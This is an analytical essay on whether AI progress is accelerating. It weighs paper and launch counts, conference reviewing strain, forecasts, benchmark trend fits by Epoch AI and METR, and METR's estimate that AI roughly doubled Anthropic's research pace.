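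*Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* comes close to this standard. It names five models with their versions and states that the researchers used them through public websites between 1 March and 1 April 2026, with reasoning features off. Readers can therefore tell that the results concern the standard mode of those products in one month, and that the same products might have done better with reasoning on, even before any newer model came out.

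## Difficulty of keeping up as evidence

Some researchers' tests are out of date by the time they are published, conferences struggle to review the papers they receive, and companies find that they based their AI plans on last year's models. Many people conclude that AI must be advancing faster, since even experts can no longer follow it.

Ethan Mollick, the Wharton professor who saw signs of self-improvement in launch dates, writes in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, that people who feel AI accelerating are probably right. He blames much of the turbulence around AI on institutions that "move at the speed of people". The organisers of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest in machine learning, wrote on its blog that they limited submissions for 2027 because there "may simply not be enough eyes" to read everything. Jenkins and Taylor, the two programme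 chairs of AAAI-26, another large conference, wrote in *We Survived! Program Chair Reflections from Running a Massive AAAI-26 Conference* (30 April 2026) that "keeping up became one of the most demanding parts of the job".

Jenkins and Taylor were talking about email. Around 70,000 authors had submitted papers to their Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) conference, and the same question often came in thousands of times. ICLR's organisers were worried about the number of papers, and only Mollick was describing what AI can do.

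### The arithmetic of reading

Someone who reads five papers a day covers 5% of a field that publishes 100 a day. If the field grows to 200 a day, they cover 2.5%, whether the additional papers contain a hundred discoveries or none.

Researchers have long published more AI papers than anyone could read. Stanford HAI counted about 280 a day in 2013 and about 700 a day in 2024, so the share that someone reading five a day could cover fell from 1.8% to 0.7%.

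People can fall further behind even if a field doesn't grow. If 100 papers come out each day and someone reads five of them, their unread pile grows by 95 a day. It reaches about 35,000 papers after one year and 69,000 after two, even though the same number of papers came out in both years.

Filtering can change the amount there is to read far more than growth in the field does. According to a fact sheet from ICLR (2026), that year's conference received 19,525 submissions, accepted 5,357 and had 224 oral presentations. At five papers a day, it would take almost 11 years to read all the submissions, almost three years to read the accepted papers, and about six weeks to read the ones presented orally. If a filter gets worse, as happened when fluent writing stopped being a sign of careful work, the field becomes harder to follow even if the research hasn't changed.

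Specialisation can offset growth in the number of papers. If the field with 200 papers a day splits into two specialities of equal size, a researcher who follows only one of them is back to reading 5% of its papers. They know less about the rest of the field than before, but specialisation would have that effect at any speed of discovery.

Duplicate work has the opposite effect. Suppose the flow of papers doubles from 100 to 200 only because authors now report every finding twice. A reader who picks five papers at random covers 2.5% of the papers but still 4.95% of the findings, compared with 5% before the doubling. They feel less up to date but have missed almost nothing more. Some authors do produce such copies. The rules for AAAI's 2027 conference prohibit near-duplicate submissions, including versions that a language model has reworded, which give an author "multiple lottery tickets"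 in review.

Discovery could also speed up without giving anyone more to read. If the average paper contained twice as much new knowledge, science would advance twice as fast, but the reader would still cover 5 of the 100 papers published.

### Reviewers at three conferences

Readers can skip papers, but a conference has to find reviewers for almost every paper it receives. In *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, reports that submissions to its main programme rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. That is an average of 18% a year, whereas ICLR submissions grew by 68% in a single year.

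| Conference | Submissions | Reviewers | Submissions per reviewer | Submissions per area chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | 11,603 | 18,325 | 0.63 | 14.1 |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 21,674 | 0.90 | 11.9 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 20,518 | 1.05 | 13.0 |
| AAAI-26 | Nearly 26,000 | More than 28,000 committee members | About 0.9 | |

Each paper needs several reviews, so the load on reviewers is substantial even though they outnumber submissions. In its retrospective on the 2026 conference, ICLR (2026) counts 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers, or 4.2 each. The fact sheet's higher reviewer count may include people who signed up but wrote no reviews.

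ICLR nearly doubled its number of area chairs, who oversee the reviews of a group of papers, so each had fewer papers than the year before. Experienced area chairs are harder to find. The NeurIPS chairs had to recruit more area chairs from people who nominated themselves, many of them new to the role, and they warn that recruiting on a larger scale makes decisions noisier. Many people also turn the work down. NeurIPS (2026) invited 1,021 reviewers to assess 477 workshop proposals for its next conference and recruited 353.

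ICLR explains the shortage by the time it takes to become an expert. A field of constant size should eventually have enough qualified reviewers, but a fast-growing one has many more newcomers than experts. For example, suppose every researcher writes one paper a year, becomes qualified to review after three years and never leaves. The number of papers per qualified reviewer is then

papers per reviewer = (1 + g)³

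where g is the field's annual growth rate. At 8.8% growth there are 1.3 papers per reviewer, and at 45% there are 3.0. The ratio stays the same for as long as the growth rate does. A permanent shortage of reviewers is therefore compatible with steady growth, while a worsening one, like ICLR's between 2025 and 2026, suggests that submissions have accelerated or that recruitment has become harder.

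Submissions can accelerate without an increase in research. In 2026, about 20% of ICLR's submissions had no author who was also serving as a reviewer, so these papers added to the reviewing load without adding reviewers. Papers in this group that went to full review were accepted about half as often as papers by committee members. ICLR also complains of "paper-shaped objects", which AI tools can produce for people who don't understand their own claims. An editor of the journal TMLR (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*) invited authors to discuss ten papers headed for rejection without review, and most could not answer basic or technical questions about their work. Those ten papers were already suspect, so they don't indicate how common the problem is.

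Resubmissions can also raise the number of submissions. If authors resubmit every rejected paper until a conference accepts it, and each attempt has the same chance, the average number of attempts per paper is 1 divided by the acceptance rate. ICLR's acceptance rate fell from 32% in 2025 to 27% in 2026. At those rates, the average would rise from 3.1 attempts to 3.6, and reviewers would eventually receive about 16% more submissions with no increase in new papers. The effect is smaller in practice because authors sometimes give up.

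ICLR 2027 may be far larger. The computer scientist Djoerd Hiemstra (2026) wrote on 8 October that it had received 60,000 submissions. He attached a screenshot of a post by the AI researcher Denny Zhou, who said this was more than in all previous years combined. Hiemstra called this "crazy" and suggested that conferences might invite their speakers instead. The figure is unofficial and could shrink. At AAAI, for instance, more than 30,000 abstracts led to nearly 26,000 papers, and ICLR planned to reject papers at random from anyone who exceeded its limits of 20 per author and one for newcomers. If 60,000 papers went to review on the 2026 terms, ICLR would need about 55,000 reviewers, or about 13 reviews from each of the 18,054 it had that year.

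A threefold rise in submissions in one year, despite new limits, would be a clear acceleration. The rise came in the same season as arXiv's record September, when the preprint server also received almost 9,000 support requests, according to The Insider. A drop in the effort needed to write a paper explains such a jump more easily than a sudden tripling of discoveries does.

The strain on reviewers can also change for reasons unrelated to the number of papers. During ICLR's 2026 review, somebody exploited a security flaw to reveal the names of authors and reviewers. ICLR had to reset scores and assign a new area chair to every submission, which added to an already heavy workload. AI-written reviews could reduce the strain. AAAI has tried them alongside human reviews, and TMLR is testing one per submission to check whether the work is sound. If they prove reliable, the backlog could disappear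 even while research speeds up.

### Firms and the newest models

Mollick's argument about organisations bears more directly on capability. In One Useful Thing, he writes that an AI plan from before the winter of 2025 described a system that could do a couple of hours of work, with many errors, and that a few months later a single prompt could produce sixteen hours of work or more. People therefore experience "a steady doubling of capability as a series of shocks".

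Steady doubling is enough to keep any fixed plan out of date. Suppose a firm rewrites its plan every January and the length of task that AI can do doubles every four months. If the first plan assumes two-hour tasks, AI can do 16-hour tasks by the following January and 128-hour tasks a year later. Each plan is off by a factor of eight within a year. Mollick says the gap only widens. It does widen in hours, from 14 to 112, but the doubling time stays the same. He also claims that several measures of AI's ability to do real work are rising faster than exponentially. That would be acceleration, but the evidence for it is the test results, not people's surprise at finding their plans out of date.

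Firms also don't need to follow every launch, and their choices suggest they don't try to. In August 2026, Tunguz examined traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models from many companies. Between November 2025 and May 2026, models within 10% of the week's best Artificial Analysis score handled only about 16% of the tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Their share fell from 17.5% in the first thirteen weeks to 14.6% in the last thirteen.

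Price is a likely reason. In the week of 10 August, six models handled 80% of the traffic that Tunguz could attribute to a named model. They delivered about 77% of the best model's performance for an average of $0.50 per million tokens, compared with $20 for Claude Fable 5. Cheaper models were also improving. The best model with public weights averaged 48% of the top score in the first thirteen weeks and 71% in the last thirteen. So a firm that ignored the latest flagship could still have been using much better AI than the year before.

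Part of the fall in the share may come from how it is defined. Suppose the best model scores 50 and a popular one scores 46, which is within 10%. When a rival releases a model that scores 53, the cutoff rises from 45 to 47.7, and all the popular model's traffic drops out of the group even if no customer changes anything. Faster progress would push models out sooner, so we can't tell from the share whether customers are slow or progress is fast. The ECI gap in academic studies has the same limitation.

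Tunguz is a venture capitalist who says that more of the companies he invests in are choosing small or open models, so he has a stake in the idea that these models are good enough. He acknowledges that OpenRouter misses traffic that goes directly to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Firms that want the strongest models may well buy from those companies, in which case his data understate demand for frontier models.

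He also quotes figures from Ramp, a company that manages business spending. A month after its launch, Claude Fable 5 accounted for 6% of the tokens that Ramp's customers bought from Anthropic and 11% of their spending there, which implies that it cost about twice as much per token as Anthropic's other models. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's most expensive mainline model, accounted for about a quarter of OpenAI's tokens. If firms had been unable to absorb any more new products, the two models would probably have done about equally badly.

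Stanford HAI's adoption figures are independent of both and suggest a different bottleneck. Most firms had found some use for AI, but few had deployed agents. To hand whole tasks to AI, firms have to make changes themselves, even when a new model is available.

### Forecasts written down beforehand

People who say that AI has progressed faster than they expected rarely wrote down their expectations, and memory is unreliable. If they had made a dated forecast, others could check it against the result. If many informed people forecast a number and the results are repeatedly higher, progress has been faster than they expected.

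The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) provides a recent test. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked AI experts, superforecasters (people with strong records at predicting events) and members of the public to forecast the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. Requiring 80% success gives a shorter horizon than the usual 50%. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

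On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This passed the public's median forecast and came within 18 minutes of the experts', with more than seven months of the year left. The median expert had expected 1.18 doublings by the end of December, and 1.05 had already occurred.

The horizon had not really doubled in the 18 days since the survey opened. The record changes only when METR publishes a measurement, so the 1.5 hours may already have been out of date when the experts saw it. A few of them may also have answered after 8 May. A horizon of 3.1 hours in May suggests that the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours for December was too low, although it could still prove correct if no better model follows.

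A forecast that turns out too low is weak evidence that progress is accelerating. The experts' median forecast has the horizon rising from 1.5 hours on 20 April to 3.4 hours on 31 December, which means doubling about every seven months. If the horizon had actually been doubling every four months for years, it would reach about 6.4 hours by the end of December, nearly twice the median forecast, and the experts would be badly surprised even though the trend had not changed.

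The experts' longer forecast makes such a surprise quite likely. The median expert expected a model to reach 80% success on tasks of eight hours or more in 2030. Getting from 3.4 hours to 8 takes 1.23 doublings. At the pace the experts expected for 2026, that would take less than nine months, so a model would reach eight hours around September 2027. If it instead took the three years to the start of 2030, the doubling time would be 29 months. The two medians may come from different people, but together they imply that progress slows to about a quarter of its speed. If the pace stays constant, the result will arrive more than two years early and many people will call it acceleration. Superforecasters gave a median of 2028, which leaves less room for this mistake.

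Surprises should be counted alongside the forecasts that came true. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. That is a serious miss for the superforecasters, but the tournament had 172 questions. If well-calibrated forecasters give 172 separate events a 2.3% chance each, about four of them should happen. One famous miss is therefore weak evidence on its own. A better test would check whether the errors across all the AI questions mostly ran in the same direction.

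Forecast revisions are informative for the same reason. Someone with unbiased expectations should be as likely to raise a forecast as to lower it, so a general shift upwards means the news was bigger than people expected. In 2025 and again in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are at level 7 and electricity is at level 8. The average expert forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the average superforecaster forecast rose from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes are small, and although 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a point, 11% lowered it by as much.

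Other forecasters were hardly surprised. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), which uses METR's horizons to predict when AI will take over programming at the leading company, reports that its forecasts became only slightly shorter. The same year of AI progress can therefore shock one group and roughly match another's expectations.

Repeated forecasts could reveal acceleration if the forecasters never changed their method. Suppose they always expect a doubling every seven months while the true doubling time is four. Each year the horizon multiplies by 8 and they expect it to multiply by 3.3, so the result is 2.4 times their forecast. If the true doubling time then falls to three months, the result becomes 4.9 times their forecast. Only the growth in the error is evidence of acceleration, because their forecasts were too low even when the pace was steady. Real forecasters learn from their mistakes,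 which shrinks their errors and can hide an acceleration completely. Extending the measured trend by a fixed rule avoids this problem, because a lasting error then means that the trend has changed.

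## Testing the indicators against measured capability

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI capabilities had accelerated by fitting eight curves to capability scores, using each curve to forecast later scores under fixed rules, and comparing the errors. Progress has probably been steady if a straight line forecasts best, and has probably changed speed if a steepening curve or a pair of lines with different slopes does better. Trends in publications and product launches can then be checked against this result.

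### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI used four measures of capability:

- The ECI, which it extended back to March 2022 with an earlier score for GPT-3.5.
- METR's 50% time horizon, converted to its natural logarithm.
- An index of mathematical ability, which Epoch AI built from models' answers to individual test questions with the same kind of S-shaped formula as the ECI.
- A similar index from WeirdML V2, a benchmark on which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

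In the formulas below, y is the score, t is the number of years since the first score, and the other letters are constants that Epoch AI fitted to the data.

| Curve | Formula | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Reasoning models have their own level and pace |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two with a break between them | The pace may change once |
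| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | The pace rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | The pace rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | The pace rises at a rate that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | The pace rises by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | The score becomes infinite on a particular date |

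Because the time horizons are logarithms, the exponential curve means in their case that the doublings themselves come faster and faster.

A quadratic with c set to zero is a straight line, so the best quadratic always fits past scores at least as well as the best straight line. Epoch AI therefore fitted each curve only to the scores up to a cutoff, which for the ECI started at June 2024, and measured its errors on later scores. It then added the next score and repeated the test. The main criterion was the typical error over the following six months. To check whether the result depended on a single model's score, Epoch AI also dropped scores one at a time, or in blocks of 10% for daily data, and counted among the best any curve that then came first at least 5% of the time.

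### Why interpolation matters

Epoch AI prepared the scores in four ways. The first used only models that set a record when they came out, and the second used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the records into daily scores. The third kept the best score flat until the next record, and the fourth interpolated along a straight line from one record to the next.

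Interpolation prevents more frequent releases from looking like faster progress. Suppose the best model companies have built improves by 12 points every year. They release it at the start and end of the first year, then monthly during the second.

| Time | Best model built | Best released, held flat | Best released, interpolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of year 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Middle of year 1 | 106 | 100 | 106 |
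| Day before the release that ends year 1 | 112 | 100 | 112 |
| End of year 1 | 112 | 112 | 112 |
| Middle of year 2 | 118 | 118 | 118 |
| End of year 2 | 124 | 124 | 124 |

With flat steps, the score doesn't move for a year, then jumps and starts to climb. A steepening curve fits this better than a straight line, even though the pace never changed. With interpolation, the score rises by 12 points each year.

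Frequent releases can also distort the forecasts' average error. If a busy month has six releases and a quiet one has one, an average over releases counts the busy month six times as much. Epoch AI therefore calculated errors day by day as well. Its main conclusions were the same for all four ways it prepared the data, so release frequency is unlikely to have produced them.

Interpolation can't correct for a change in how long companies hold finished models back, which also alters the apparent pace.

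### The change of pace in 2024

The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all accelerated. Fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts of these measures overall. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump, then progressed about two to three times as fast as other models. Several steepening curves also forecast well, so the analysis can't give a precise growth rate. Epoch AI cautions that "reasoning" is a loose label. Companies also began to use much more reinforcement learning, and more computing per answer, within the same few months.

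WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line gave the best forecast of its scores. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The data also include only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, which makes a change in trend hard to detect.

The three positive results are not independent confirmations, because all of them rely heavily on mathematics and programming. In both fields a computer can check the answer automatically, so companies can easily train models by trial and reward. Progress in writing a persuasive legal brief or running a project may not have sped up as much. The choice of curves also matters, because most of the eight could only go straight or bend upwards. Only the reasoning split and the piecewise line allowed for a slowdown.

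Using data to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the ECI record has risen at a steady 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024. The best non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year. The public frontier therefore sped up once and then kept the same pace for two years. On this measure, progress in early 2026 was faster than in 2023, but there was little evidence from public models that it was still accelerating.

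Reasoning models may not explain the whole change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% rise in the ECI's growth rate to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. The top score among non-reasoning models also began to rise faster. It rose by 3.8 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, or 3 points a year, and then by 7.6 points in the eight months to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, or about 11 points a year. These periods are short and the scores are uncertain by several points, but something besides reasoning was probably improving the models too.

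GPT-4 also makes the earlier period look slow. It was so far ahead of its rivals at release that the record barely moved for a year, although other companies improved quickly as they caught up. A comparison that starts just after GPT-4's release leaves out the large gain it brought.

The latest record may be a second break in the trend. If the record had kept rising 14 points a year from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025, it would have reached about 168 by November 2026. Globaïa shows a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 that month. The six-point difference is nearly half a year of progress at the old pace, but one model isn't enough to show whether the slope has changed.

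### Time horizons and their ceiling

Time horizons also grew faster after 2023. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, compares METR's original doubling time of seven months with a newer one of 3.5 months. Globaïa gives the trend since 2023. The last column is calculated from the doubling times.

| Trend | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| METR's original estimate, starting in 2019 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
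| Since 2023 | 129 days | 7.1 times |
| Since 2024 | 3.5 months | 10.8 times |

The size of the acceleration depends on where one places the break in the trend. If the doubling time fell from 7 months to 3.5, the growth rate on a logarithmic scale doubled. Epoch AI places the break in October 2024 and finds a 40% increase in the rate, which would only shorten a doubling time of seven months to five. *METR Time Horizons* also considers that the faster pace may be temporary, with the doubling time returning to seven months by the end of 2026.

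Each measurement is very uncertain. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is 11 times the bottom, which is about three and a half doublings, or 15 months of progress at one doubling every 129 days. Trends are more reliable than single scores because a task set that is slightly too easy raises every model's horizon together and leaves the growth rate much the same.

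METR's tasks have also become too easy for the best models. By April 2026 the longest time horizon was about 17 hours, but METR considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The time horizon is therefore useful for dating the acceleration of 2024, but it can't show whether another began in the summer of 2026.

An S-shaped curve, which steepens and then levels off, can also fit the horizons that have been read as exponential growth. One such fit from February 2026 puts the inflection point, where growth starts to slow, in the past, whereas METR's own S-shaped fits had put it far in the future. A more elaborate model treats basic ability and reasoning as two separate S-shaped curves. Under that model, recent growth would have come from gains in reasoning as basic ability levelled off, and it would slow soon unless a third advance followed.

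A standard S-shaped curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. If the horizon followed such a curve and had passed the inflection point by Opus 4.5, it would level off at no more than about 9 hours 40 minutes. The later measurement of about 17 hours is well above that, so this simple version now looks wrong, though the error bars leave some room for it. The two-part version is harder to rule out because each new advance can add another curve. It is a good reason not to extend the exponential for years, but it doesn't change the acceleration already measured.

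### Papers and launches on the same dates

The table compares capability with the publication and launch figures from earlier counts. The "before" and "after" periods differ slightly between rows because the sources divide the years differently.

| Indicator | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning papers on arXiv, growth per year | 18% (2022–2024) | 18% (2024–2026) |
| Average gap between flagship launches, Segreto | 38 days (2023), 29 days (2024) | 14 days (2025), 8 days (2026) |
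| Median gap between launches, ARK | 37.5 days (2023), 13.5 days (2024) | 17 days (2025), 11 days (early 2026) |
| Best ECI score, gain per year | 6 points (non-reasoning models) | 14 points (since September 2024) |
| Doubling time of the 50% time horizon | 7 months (original estimate) | 3.5 months (since 2024) |

When capability progress accelerated in 2024, the number of papers was growing much more slowly than in the late 2010s. Submissions across arXiv surged in the summer of 2026, but the public ECI record was still rising at the pace it had kept since 2024. Anyone who judged capability by the number of papers would have missed the 2024 acceleration and inferred a dramatic one in 2026.

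The gaps between launches shortened, but the two counts differ on when. ARK's median gap fell most in 2024, when the pace of capability gains also changed, and then rose. Segreto's average gap fell most in 2025, after that pace had settled, and kept falling in 2026.

Even a perfect match between launches and capability would be weak evidence. Four yearly figures give only three year-to-year changes, so the largest change in a launch count would fall in the same year as the largest change in capability one time in three by chance. A launch count that grows steadily will also show shorter gaps between launches after 2024 than before it, regardless of capability. Finding a real break in the trend would require knowing how fast launches were growing for several years before 2024, but Segreto's count starts in March 2023.

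The counts are also small. Segreto's total doubled from 12 launches in 2024 to 24 in 2025. If launches came at random at a constant rate of 18 a year, two successive years would differ by 12 or more about one time in twenty. The doubling is therefore probably real, but the rise from 8 launches in 2023 to 12 in 2024 could easily be chance.

Monthly figures would help with dating, but a wave of investment could still speed up all three series without one of them driving another.

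### What doubled at Anthropic

Public scores also leave out whatever companies have built but not released. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing, and about 15 interviews with staff. METR published its report on 5 November.

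Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's main conclusion that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities "on well-specified tasks" at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers only Anthropic, and only tasks with clear instructions and checkable results, so it does not show that the whole industry was moving twice as fast.

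METR fitted lines to scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. According to Globaïa, scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 is partly a judgement, because it also allows for doubts about the index itself.

The system card that Anthropic published with Claude Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher, mainly because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three unreleased models finished training between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz notes that the results for public models alone could instead be interpreted as a single jump when Mythos arrived and an otherwise unchanged pace.

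The result also depends on the date chosen for the break. In the spring, when Mythos Preview was the newest model, Anthropic tried two dates. A break at Opus 4.5 gave growth of 15.5 points a year before and 28.8 after, a ratio of 1.9. A break at Opus 4.6, one release later, gave 15.7 and 67.4, a ratio of 4.3. The larger ratio depended almost entirely on Mythos Preview. Six months and several models later, METR's estimate was close to the smaller ratio.

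If METR includes other companies' models, the acceleration falls to 1.4 times. One explanation is that Anthropic started behind. On the public ECI, its best model was 3.4 points below the record in mid-October 2025. By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 held the record, 15.6 points above Anthropic's earlier best, so more than a fifth of that gain was catching up. But 1.4 could be too low. METR thinks other companies may have tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, which would make the old industry-wide pace look faster than it was.

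### How much of it AI caused

METR estimates that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. If progress is twice as fast overall and AI accounts for 80% of that speedup on a logarithmic scale, AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7, and other causes speed it up by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15. METR calls the 80% very uncertain and thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. It is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. AI mostly helped human researchers and could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

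Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to verify, but said that revealing the causes of the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team.

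There are still some reasons to trust the conclusion. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR also criticised Anthropic's public risk report from August, judging that it understated the acceleration. Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration.

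uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* gives a German translation of METR's list of possible errors in the estimate. The estimate could be too high because the AECI favours tasks with checkable answers, because causes other than AI contributed, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It could be too low because some growth rates rose further in recent months, because more research tasks are becoming automated, or because the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than models' practical impact.

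The same data also fit two possibilities. AI may have increased Anthropic's pace once, or each better model may speed up work on the next. Globaïa reports that in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, 2027 would bring about two years of progress at the old rate in the first case and four to five years in the second. A year of scores can't distinguish the two cases because both begin with a steeper line, and the difference would appear only if the slope kept rising.

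### Productivity is not the pace of progress

Anthropic's employees reported much larger effects. In informal polls, users of its most capable internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into them and a company may not speed up as much as its individual employees do.

In a production function where progress is proportional to labour raised to the power β, 12 times as much effective labour multiplies the pace by 12^β if nothing else changes. For the pace to double, β would have to be about 0.28. Labour's exponent was about 0.8 in Douglas and Verstyuk's formula for research output, which would make progress more than seven times as fast. So either the employees greatly overestimated their productivity, or frontier research depends much less on labour than that formula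 implies, perhaps because researchers must wait for computing to run their experiments.

"Productive" also needs a careful definition. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict test for a fourfold gain. Anthropic should be indifferent between keeping its current AI help and losing it but having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The article considers it very unlikely that Anthropic's models had reached that level. Finishing one coding task in a quarter of the time would not meet this test.

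Surveys elsewhere found smaller gains. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) reported a median 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work, but a threefold increase in speed. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI helped them. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's use of a staff survey because of the survey's small sample and the way it framed the questions.

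Experiments avoid the need for self-reports, but they have become harder to run. In METR's study from early 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer to complete tasks when they used AI tools. METR started a larger experiment with newer tools that August, but concluded that the results were unreliable because more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI (METR, 2026). Those developers probably benefit most from AI, so their absence makes the measured benefit too small.

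Code output gives another estimate. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, starts from Anthropic's report that its staff merge eight times as much code as before AI, and argues that coding agents alone make each researcher more than twice as productive. The research gain depends on how well code can replace other work. If research needs code and everything else in fixed proportions, eight times as much useful code means eight times as much research. If code is only an easily produced substitute for other work, researchers will use far more of it and gain less. Kwa finds that productivity more than doubles under every model he tries, but he assumes that today's code is as concise and as good as the old code. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

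### Indicators that could replace the counts

The most useful replacement would be the measure METR used, a company's capability scores including those of unreleased models. If companies dated each score by when the model finished training, delays and restricted launches would no longer distort the trend. But outsiders would need regular access, as well as tests hard enough that the best models don't complete nearly every task.

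Effective compute avoids benchmark scales. It is the amount of computing used in training, adjusted for better algorithms, so a method that halves the computing needed for the same result doubles effective compute. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) uses it to define a threefold acceleration, under which two years bring as large a relative increase as six years did before. If effective compute normally grew tenfold a year, it would have to grow a millionfold in two years instead of a hundredfold. The definition is demanding and its unit is meaningful, but companies keep the necessary data secret, and some forecasters in METR's pilot seem to have interpreted the question differently.

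Anthropic has also begun to measure how much of its research AI carries out. It divided the work into 378 kinds of task and had Claude rate AI's role in each from 0 (no AI) to 5 (full automation). Globaïa reports that the share Claude led, with a person approving the result, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, and that no task was fully automated. Claude's ratings matched those of staff exactly 59% of the time, while two staff members rating the same task agreed exactly 35% of the time.

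Such an index tracks who does the work, not how fast it goes. If the tasks that Claude led had taken 26% of all research time and now took none, research would be about 1.35 times as fast, because the other tasks would still take 74% of the original time. The real effect could be larger because AI also helps with the other tasks, or smaller because people must check Claude's work. Quality also matters. In a study listed in METR's *Notes*, the maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests.

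Revenue is easier to observe, and customers have a reason to pay more for models that do more. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But he attributes the faster growth to Anthropic's increasing share of the total, since Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year while OpenAI's grew three- to fourfold.

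Pooling can create this acceleration by itself, as it can with launches. Suppose one company starts with 90% of revenue and grows 3.5-fold every year, while the other starts with 10% and grows tenfold. Total revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed.
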